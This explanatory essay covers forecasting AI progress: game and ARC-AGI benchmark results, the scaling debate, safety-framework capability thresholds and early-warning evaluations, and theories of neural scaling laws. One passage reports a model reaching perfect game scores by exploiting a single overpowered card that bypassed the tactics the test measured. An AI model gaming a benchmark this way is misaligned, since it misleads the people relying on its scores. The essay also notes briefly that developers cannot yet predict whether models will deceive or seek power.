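Epoch AI's EBR-bench measures whether a model gets better with practice. Models repeatedly play part of Earthborne Rangers, a card game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch chose the game because it is obscure, needs little spatial reasoning and rewards planning. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through the part used in the test, in which players can complete up to 21 objectives. Models get the rulebook, a card database and a map, and can keep notes. Only the final playthroughs count, so models can experiment in the earlier ones.

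Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 1, 2026) found that language models' scores stayed roughly flat over as many as 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives of an experienced human player. The models' main mistake was taking too much fatigue, which removes cards from a player's deck and ends the day when the deck is empty. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue a round, and a player making random moves takes 3.5. Two of the best models then available, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, took 2.1, which left them about half as many rounds per day as the expert. They also kept choosing similar decks, although the choice of deck could double the maximum score. A written strategy guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

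These results fitted what Marcus, Sutton and Sutskever had said. Epoch concluded that models were still fairly limited by the range of situations their training covered, but warned that the models might play better with a different setup.

The results changed within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that frontier models now play better on average than the median person, and occasionally as well as the best. The human figures come from 13 people who each played for up to 60 hours under conditions close to the models'. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. The best human player had used the card too. Epoch then banned it because it let players bypass much of the tactics that the test was meant to measure. Finding such a card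 is arguably a good example of learning a game, but a benchmark result that depends on one trick is weak evidence of any other ability.

A model may score high because it started out better rather than because it learned from practice, so Epoch compares its result after ten playthroughs with its result when it gets only two and has to score immediately. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 gained 5 objectives from the extra practice in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained 2 or 3. Epoch calls the improvement modest. Memory settings matter almost as much. GPT-5.5 scored 13 percentage points higher, or nearly 3 objectives, when the software condensed its history more often.

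EBR-bench cannot fully test Sutton's claim, because the models learn only by writing notes and summaries. Their parameters do not change, and he would not count this as the kind of learning he means. The distinction matters to a forecaster only if notes stop working at some point, for example when a job takes months to master. EBR-bench is too short to show whether that happens, since each run consists of ten playthroughs that take hours each.

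### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet has tied his objection to a series of public tests, so the evidence on it is easier to judge. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he argued that skill is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can buy any amount of skill at one task with enough data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, a system's intelligence is the average, over many tasks, of

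generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the information it receives while learning. A chess program that needs millions of games to become a champion has great skill but low intelligence by this measure. Chollet expected language models to do well on familiar tasks and badly on new ones, however large they became. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprints his earlier remark that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" by drawing the industry towards language models.

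His first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every enclosed shape with yellow, and another to extend each line until it hits an obstacle. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and objects. Each has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

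For several years the results supported Chollet. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far stronger model, scored only 5% in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The preview version scored 76% within the test's cost limit and 88% with much more compute. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough.

ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles, many of which combine several rules. People take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with half a minute for the originals. Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that o3 scored 3%. A public contest run that year by ARC Prize, the non-profit that Chollet co-founded, drew 1,455 teams, and the winner scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a program proposes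 a solution, checks it and tries to improve it. ARC Prize reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, at $2.20 a puzzle. Its *Results* page lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% in November 2026, 18 months after o3 scored 3%.

One much smaller result gives Marcus some support. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. The program solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural network, it scored 32% on the contest's leaderboard. Rules and networks seem to work better together when compute is scarce, but the best general-purpose models score about three times as high.

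ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to work out the controls and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve every game. The score depends partly on how many actions a player uses compared with people, because a player who understands a game needs fewer. No frontier model reached 1% at launch.

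ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of connecting a model to the games. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted setup uses the developer's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
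|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | Best model at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 | – | Under 1% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

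The gap between the two setups started an argument. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributed the near-perfect result to the software around Astra. Chollet had already said, in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that software written for the benchmark is off limits but general settings that every customer can use are acceptable. The adapted setup fits that rule, and a person playing the games also remembers earlier turns. The extra memory cannot explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months between two OpenAI models, because both scores came from the standard setup.

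Astra also beat people on efficiency, which is central to Chollet's definition. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

A defender of Chollet could reply that the denominator of his formula includes what a system knew beforehand as well as its actions in a game, and Astra's training involved vastly more text and practice than any person gets. If developers trained it on thousands of similar games, its success would owe more to experience and less to intelligence. Some results suggest that skill on one test does not carry over to the next. In October 2026 DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78% on ARC-AGI-2 and 6% on ARC-AGI-3, and in November a small model from the AI company Thinking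 Machines scored 82% and 3%. But the largest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all do very well on both. A forecaster who relied on Chollet's argument in 2025 would have expected much slower progress.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his date for AGI, but he has not concluded that AGI is here. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself. ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which weakens any accusation that it is now changing its standard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*,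 gives a practical reason for caution. GPT-6.2 Astra seemed to him very intelligent but in many ways less useful than before, and he kept using another model for most of his work.

### What counts as scaling

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. When asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of those who answered thought it unlikely or very unlikely. Sceptics often cite this figure as evidence of what experts believe about language models, but the question did not mention them. "Current approaches" could mean pretraining alone or everything companies were doing at the time, including reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The answers also predate nearly all the results in the table.

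The wider argument has the same ambiguity. The sceptics have good evidence against scaling in the narrow sense, which means training a bigger network on more text and changing nothing else. Four years of larger pretrained models raised the ARC-AGI-1 score by 5 percentage points, and a new kind of training then raised it by 70 more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In Antithesis' 2026 interview *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, Marcus argued that companies had also quietly adopted symbolic methods, for instance in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, while publicly insisting that scaling was enough.

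In the broad sense, scaling means putting more compute into any general method that keeps improving with it. Neither Amodei's 2017 memo nor Sutton's essay tied scaling to next-token prediction. By this definition, o3 and Astra are successes for scaling, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning are also ways to use more compute. Tool use is harder to classify. A model that writes and runs a program is using a symbolic system that people designed, but the model learned when and how to use that system.

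Astra's results don't show which of the two readings is right. In the adapted setup, it scored 96.7% on ARC-AGI-3 even with its reasoning setting switched off, so the ability must come largely from its training and its memory. But pretraining and reinforcement learning change the same parameters, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each contributed.

Both camps can use the ambiguity to avoid being proved wrong. A believer can credit scaling for any success that used a lot of compute, and a sceptic can dismiss a success because the system was no longer a pure language model. Predictions that a specific kind of system will not be able to do something by a certain date are more informative. Sceptics' recent predictions of this kind have done badly in games and puzzles and better in robotics.

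The distinction still matters for forecasting. If existing methods only need more compute, a forecaster can extrapolate from spending and hardware. If progress needs a new idea every few years, each as important as training models to reason, its pace also depends on when people or AI systems have those ideas. Forecasters can't use the growth in compute to predict when such ideas will arrive, whether the method behind o3 or the continual learning that Sutton and Sutskever want.

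## The case that forecasts need an account of the mechanism

A third group of researchers accepts the scaling curves but objects to what forecasters infer from them. They argue that nobody can safely say which abilities the next model will have, or when a particular one will arrive, without an account of the mechanisms, which are the computations inside a trained model that produce given behaviours. These researchers do not predict that language models will hit a ceiling, and some expect very fast progress. Several of them work for companies that build the models.

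### A smooth average with uneven parts

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) pointed out that loss falls predictably as models grow, but specific abilities appear on no obvious schedule. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8% of the time, and the full 175-billion-parameter model was correct 80% of the time.

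Any one task accounts for a tiny fraction of the tokens a model predicts. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a three-digit sum, and a larger model gives the right answer a probability of 90% instead of 1%. Its loss on those tokens falls by ln 90, or 4.5 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.000045 nats. The Marin team's loss forecasts were unusually accurate, but they were still off by 400 times that amount. A forecaster could match that accuracy and still not know whether the model can add. Researchers disagree about how sudden such jumps are, but a gradual improvement in addition would be just as invisible in the average loss.

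Ganguli and colleagues made the comparison with the weather before Amodei did. It shows that knowing the mechanism isn't enough for a long-range forecast. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air, yet they can't say much about the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead, because small errors in measuring today's atmosphere keep growing. If the errors double every two days, measuring ten times more accurately extends the forecast by less than a week. But knowing the equations did let meteorologists work out roughly where their limit lies, which nobody can yet do for language models.

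*Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (Bowman, 2023) agreed that models predictably become more capable as developers spend more, but argued that a developer who trains a larger one is "buying a mystery box". Researchers seem to have discovered only after training GPT-3 that it could learn practical tasks from a few examples. Several months after its public release, they found that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning. Better curve-fitting would not have helped forecasters predict these abilities, because they can only extrapolate a score that someone has thought to measure.

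Even when there is a score to extrapolate, past improvement may be a poor guide to future improvement. Bowman described 202 tasks from BIG-Bench, a broad benchmark, on which scores tended to rise with model size overall but could rise gradually, jump, stay level, fall or go up and down on individual tasks. *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* found that recent improvement on a task had no power to predict how much the next model would improve on it. Those results are from models of 2022 and earlier, but *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still lists the diversity of scaling behaviour as a major obstacle to extrapolation.

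Those who forecast from trends can answer that a forecast often needs only the average. To estimate when models will do most office work better than people, a forecaster may not need to know which skills come first, since skills that arrive earlier than expected partly offset those that arrive later. But the average doesn't help predict a single ability that matters by itself, such as breaking into computer systems.

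### Two curves through the same points

Even for the average, a good fit can mislead, as Mlodozeniec and Frei found. Take two formulas for loss, where C is compute measured in multiples of the smallest training run:

- Curve 1: C^−0.05
- Curve 2: 0.2 + 0.8·C^−0.0708

Curve 1 falls towards zero and Curve 2 towards a floor of 0.2.

| Compute | Curve 1 | Curve 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10³ | 0.71 | 0.69 |
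| 10⁶ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10¹² | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.13 | 0.24 |

The curves agree within 3% from C = 1 to C = 10⁶, so a researcher with slightly noisy measurements over that range could not tell which was right. Suppose an ability appears when loss reaches 0.25. Curve 1 reaches that loss at about C = 10¹² and Curve 2 at about C = 10¹⁷. If compute grew tenfold a year, the two predicted dates would be five years apart. If the ability needed a loss of 0.19, it would never appear under Curve 2.

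Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one theory. Statistical tests can rule out some candidates. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, which level off much faster, and the power law's mean squared error was at least 5 times smaller in nearly every case, and sometimes 100 times smaller. But that comparison doesn't separate the two curves in the table, because both are power laws, one with a floor. More precise measurements or much larger training runs could eventually separate them, but the larger runs are what the forecaster is trying to predict. To choose between the curves in advance, the forecaster would have to know what generates the curve, and in particular whether it has a floor and where. Ganguli and colleagues noted that the floor for real text is hard to estimate beforehand, and that important abilities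 might emerge as models approach it.

The choice of formula is still open. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) compares a new one with five earlier ones on the same data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticises the usual practice of reporting one best curve and treats extrapolation as inherently uncertain, even with the more flexible formulas.

How much this matters depends on how far ahead one is forecasting. At C = 10⁷, ten times beyond the data, the two curves differ by only 2%. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate extrapolation to scales ten times larger in several dimensions at once, using a fitted formula and no account of what the networks had learned. A developer planning its next model may need nothing more. At C = 10¹¹, five orders of magnitude beyond the data, the curves differ by 18%. Aschenbrenner expected effective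 compute to grow by about five orders of magnitude in the four years to the end of 2027.

Boyle's law is one of several useful rules that came before their explanations. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from an 18-year cycle some two thousand years before Newton, and insurers used mortality tables when doctors could not explain most deaths. Forecasters therefore do not always need to know the mechanism, but these forecasts were of events that had happened many times before under much the same conditions. AI has overtaken people at many separate tasks, which gives forecasters some record to work from, but it has never overtaken them at everything.

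### Not knowing what is missing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar argument about predicting dates in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He recalled that in 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. They flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. To know that AGI is decades off, people would have to know which advances are missing and how hard each is to find, and he doubted that they could know this before AGI was built. He thought people could rarely predict the timing of such developments with confidence more than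 a year or two ahead.

He once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a high score on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50 to 60%, and the researcher expected them to stay below 80%. Within months the best result was around 70%, so the prediction still held but looked much less safe.

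Yudkowsky picked his historical examples in hindsight, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. Wright and Fermi relied on their own sense of how hard the problem was, whereas today's forecasters have measurements of compute and test scores. Those measurements are better evidence than a hunch, but they don't show how many pieces are missing. Yudkowsky was arguing against people who were sure that AGI was distant, and the same reasoning counts against anyone who is sure it will come soon.

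He also predicted that the signs of AGI would remain open to dispute until the end, and so far they have. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI, but Chollet was not convinced.

### Amodei's two positions

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei argued that because developers don't understand the mechanisms inside their models, they "cannot meaningfully predict" whether a model will deceive people or seek power. He compared training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and growing conditions but can't predict the exact shape. He still forecast rapid progress in the same essay, calling progress in AI inexorable and writing that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

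These positions are compatible because one is about how much models will be able to do and the other is about what they will do with those abilities. Amodei wants better interpretability, the research that tries to find and describe the mechanisms, mainly so that developers can diagnose dangerous tendencies. He doesn't present it as a way to predict when AGI will arrive. But "geniuses" describes abilities, so his forecast relies on the same unproved links between loss, scores and human skill as everyone else's. If a model's exact structure is unpredictable, like the shape of a growing plant, that is also a reason to doubt precise dates for particular abilities.

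He bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years. If his earliest date for the geniuses was right, developers would have to decide how to handle them without that tool.

### Precautions that depend on a warning

The timing of particular abilities matters because developers have tied their precautions to it. Their safety frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra security or limits on release. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. If a developer learns of a dangerous ability only after a model has it, someone could steal the model while engineers are still improving security.

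Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) defines "critical capability levels" for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. Google's staff run "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to each level, and set an alert threshold below it. The alert is meant to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then assesses the risk and draws up a response plan.

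The gap between the alert and the critical level implies a forecast of how much ability will rise between assessments. Suppose the critical level corresponds to 80 points on some test and the alert to 60. The gap is wide enough only if ability rises by less than 20 points between assessments. If one model scores 55 and its successor scores 85, the alert comes too late. Google says it may test more often or move the alert if the rate of progress makes the gap inadequate, so it sets the gap partly from recent trends. That works as long as the ability keeps improving at roughly its recent pace.

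Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin of scale between the warning and the threshold. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that its techniques "aren't capable of giving confident buffer predictions" and that it had relied on observation and rough estimates instead. That statement remains on its policy page, last updated in May (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk minimal while abilities improved fairly smoothly, but thought that quantitative predictions might become necessary. By February 2026, it was having trouble assessing even finished models. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective.

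One reply is that frequent testing makes forecasting less important, and OpenAI's experience with Astra gives this some support. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, that after a few days of test results it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. It released the model less than four weeks later. Testing found the problem before release, as OpenAI intended, but only after the model existed. A forecast made before training would have given the company and everyone else more time to prepare.

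### What a forecaster would need to know

Forecasters need to know how mechanisms change with scale, or which measurable quantity an ability depends on. A discovery about a single model may not provide this. If researchers worked out exactly how one model adds numbers, they could predict when that model would make mistakes, but not what a model ten times larger would learn.

A small first step toward explaining the mechanism is to understand how a test turns probabilities into a score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model can give the right answer a higher probability and still get no credit, because a wrong answer remains more probable. If the right answer rises from 2% to 4% while a wrong answer rises from 3% to 5%, the loss on the right answer falls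 by 0.69 nats but the score stays at zero. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict the probabilities of the wrong answers, and the paper's results suggest that these might follow scaling laws too.

Knowing which parts make up a task would also help. If a job takes 20 steps and every step has to succeed, raising a model's reliability on each step from 80% to 95% raises its chance of finishing from about 1% to 36%. Someone who tracked the steps could see the rise coming while the overall score was still close to zero. But *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) warns that we may not know how to break many real tasks into simpler, predictable parts, especially before anyone has solved them.

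Fermi's reactor shows what a fuller theory can do. His team built it in layers of graphite and uranium. If each neutron leads on average to k new ones, a single stray neutron produces 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99, and at k = 1 the reaction sustains itself. Someone who plotted only the neutron counts would have seen them rise faster and faster, without knowing at which layer the reaction would become self-sustaining. Fermi's team knew from theory to plot a quantity that would fall to zero at that point. From measurements on the unfinished reactor, they correctly predicted that this would happen at around the 57th layer.

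For language models, the equivalent would be a quantity that researchers could measure inside small models, and a theory of how it grows with scale and at what value a given ability appears. A forecaster could then estimate the compute needed for that ability before any model had shown it. Google instead bases its alert thresholds on test results, expert judgement and other evidence about the models it has already built.

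## Why loss falls with scale: the competing theories

Several theories try to explain why a model's avoidable loss, the part above the floor, falls as a power law. Most trace the exponents to some property of the text, so a different kind of text should give a different exponent. Newer theories trace them to how the models are built, in which case the exponents should be much the same for any text. The difference matters because a small change in an exponent has a large effect on the resources needed to reduce loss. Halving the data penalty takes 8 times as much text if the data exponent is one third, but about 140 times as much if it is 0.14.

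### The dimension of the data

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed an early theory, which compares learning to approximating a smooth curve with short straight lines. Halving the length of the lines cuts the gap between them and the curve to about a quarter, and the squared gap to about a sixteenth. Halving the length takes twice as many pieces for a curve, four times as many for a surface, and 2^d times as many in *d* dimensions. If the number of pieces grows in proportion to the number of parameters N, the width of each piece shrinks as N^(−1/d). Loss depends on the squared gap, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

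Here *d* is the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. When *d* is large, the power law should hold over a wide range of model sizes. If *d* is 50, halving the width of the pieces would take about 10¹⁵ times as many parameters.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on small networks that learned to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated *d* from the distances between the trained networks' internal states, and it was close to 4 divided by the measured exponent. The match was also good for a simple image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, but not for language models. The exponent of 0.076 from Kaplan's 2020 study implies a *d* of about 53, but the measured value in a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters was above 90. The theory allows this, because it only requires the exponent to be at least 4/d. But more recent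 fits, which include a floor, put the exponent near 0.35, which implies a *d* of about 11 and makes the mismatch much larger.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. The distance from a new case to the nearest training example shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of training examples and d is the dimension of the data. In the paper's image experiments, changing the pictures or adding noise altered the exponent, but merging the categories did not. This supports the idea that the exponent depends on the data, but it doesn't show that dimension is the relevant property of text.

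### Skills learned in order of use

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) assumes that knowledge comes in separate pieces, which it calls quanta but which can more simply be called skills. A quantum might be a fact, a grammatical pattern or a method of adding numbers, and a model either has it or lacks it.

Suppose that predicting each token takes exactly one skill. Rank the skills by how often the text calls for them, and let the probability that a token needs skill number *k* be

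p_k = k^−(a+1) / Z

where *a* is a positive number and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Common skills reduce the loss most, so the model learns them first. Its loss is E on a token whose skill it has, and E + G on any other. After learning the first *n* skills, its average loss is

L = E + G × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum is roughly the area under the curve k^−(a+1)/Z beyond *n*, which is n^−a/(aZ). The avoidable loss is therefore

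L − E ≈ (G/aZ) × n^−a

Two more assumptions turn this into scaling laws. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to N, and the avoidable loss falls as N^−a. If the model needs τ examples of a skill to learn it, the last skill it learns from D tokens satisfies D × p_n = τ. Because p_n falls as n^−(a+1), *n* grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the avoidable loss falls as D^−b, where b = a/(a+1). The data exponent *b* is therefore always smaller than the parameter exponent *a*.

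With *a* at 0.4, *b* is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29:

| Skills learned | Tokens that need a missing skill | Model size (relative) | Training text (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 13% | 10 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 100 | 630 |
| 10,000 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 16,000 |

The text has to grow faster than the model because each new skill is rarer than the last.

In this theory, a model learns each skill suddenly, but its average loss falls smoothly because the curve is the sum of thousands of small drops. Like three-digit addition, each skill affects too few tokens to show up in the average. For example, only about one token in 50,000 needs the thousandth skill.

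Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data built to meet its assumptions. The data contained 500 puzzles, whose frequencies followed the formula for p_k with *a* set to 0.4. To solve a puzzle, a network had to determine whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones included an odd number of ones. The researchers trained simple networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 units on 10,000 to 5 million examples. The networks went from failing a puzzle to solving it at a particular scale, while the average loss followed a power law. The exponents only roughly matched the theory's predictions. As training went on, for example, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29, because the networks learned the rare puzzles sooner than expected.

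The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of several models from the open Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens from The Pile, a public text collection. Loss dropped suddenly at one model size on some tokens, but on most it fell at several sizes. Perhaps most tokens depend on several skills, or learning is gradual. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything comes in discrete pieces.

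They also looked for skills in the smallest Pythia model by grouping 10,000 tokens according to which parameters training would adjust to predict each one better. One group consisted of numbers that continued a sequence. If the groups are skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of about 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Barkeshli and colleagues later found that leaving out the floor had nearly halved the scaling exponent behind this prediction. A corrected prediction would be about 1.16. The measurement is consistent with both predictions, so it provides little support for the theory.

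The prediction that *b* is smaller than *a* is easier to check. Hoffmann's original constants agree with it, with *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.28, close to the predicted 0.25. But when Besiroglu's team refitted the same data, they got 0.35 for *a* and 0.37 for *b*, while the theory predicts 0.26 for *b*. If the refit is right, at least one of the theory's simplifying assumptions is wrong. Michaud and colleagues pointed out that the derivation treats size and data as separate limits, which is likely the faulty assumption because larger models learn more from the same text.

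### Overlapping concepts

Inside a model, each token or concept corresponds to a direction in a space with *m* dimensions, where *m* is the model's width. The models in the studies below have widths of at most a few thousand, but need to represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts. Only *m* directions can all be at right angles to one another, so models store more concepts than they have dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, meaning that activating one concept slightly activates others.

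Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argued in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* that interference explains why wider models have lower loss. In a model of width *m*, one concept's direction can serve as the first of *m* axes at right angles to one another. For any other direction of length 1, the squares of its *m* coordinates add up to 1. If that direction is random, each square averages 1/*m*, including the square of its overlap with the first concept. Loss from interference is proportional to the squared overlap, so doubling the width halves that loss.

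They tested this with a small model, adapted from earlier work at Anthropic, that compresses up to 10,240 features into *m* numbers and is trained to reconstruct them. They controlled how much the features overlapped by changing a training setting called weight decay. With little overlap, the model stored the most common features cleanly and ignored the rest. Its loss then depended on how often the ignored features occurred, much as in the theory of skills, and followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did. With strong overlap, loss fell roughly as 1/*m* whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line. The main exception was a power law so steep that a few features dominated, which made loss fall faster.

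Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the last layer, which turns internal states into scores for tokens, the average squared overlap fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on model size fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. They calculated an exponent of 0.88 for the Chinchilla models.

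The agreement is impressive because the theory fixed the exponent at 1 in advance. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that measurements of the last layer do not identify what makes loss fall throughout the network. Other mechanisms can also produce an exponent of 1. Bahri and colleagues derived one from how random variation averages out in very wide networks, though Liu's team considers that argument relevant mainly to networks with more capacity than their data require. As a better test, the review recommends changing the width or the feature frequencies and checking whether the measured interference predicts the change in loss.

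### Predicting the exponent from text

The theories above explain exponents that people had already measured. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) calculates the data exponent from two properties of the text, without fitting any constants to the scaling curve.

Their idea is that more training text lets a model make use of words further back. Tokens that are far apart are less strongly correlated, and the correlation at a distance of *n* tokens falls as n^−β. In a sample of D tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about D^(−1/2). A model can learn a real correlation only if it stands out from that noise, so the greatest useful distance, n*, is where the two are equal:

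n*^−β = D^(−1/2), which gives n* = D^(1/(2β))

The other property is how much the extra context helps. The gap between uncertainty about the next token and its floor shrinks as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens available. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within its reach, n*, its avoidable loss is proportional to n*^−γ, or D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, γ is 0.325 and β is 0.88, so the predicted exponent, γ/(2β), is 0.185. For WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, γ is 0.265 and β is 0.94, which gives 0.141. Cagnetta and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models on both datasets, and LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, using different amounts of text. The loss curves agreed with the predictions within the margins of error. As the theory also predicts, the separate curves for predictions from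 1, 2, 3 or more preceding tokens merged into one when suitably rescaled.

This is the best evidence that the data determine the exponent, because the researchers made a different prediction for each dataset and both were accurate. One weakness is that there are too many possible contexts to measure γ by counting, so the researchers estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several kinds of model gave similar values, including one based on matching word sequences, so γ seems to be a property of the text. A more serious weakness is that n* reached only a few tens of tokens in these experiments, whereas leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once.

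### Power laws from data that have none

Some theories derive the scaling law from power laws in text. To test whether those power laws are necessary, Barkeshli and colleagues trained models on random walks, which lack them. They linked about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 connections and treated each point as a token. A walk moves from each point to a randomly chosen neighbour, and the model has to predict the next point. Neither the frequencies of the points nor the correlations between them follow a power law. The loss of two-layer versions of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, still followed a power law.

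They then trained two-layer models on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text reproduced only how often one token follows another in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The next kind was generated by small language models, and the most realistic was the web pages themselves.

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
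| Token pairs copied from web text | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer model | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer model | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

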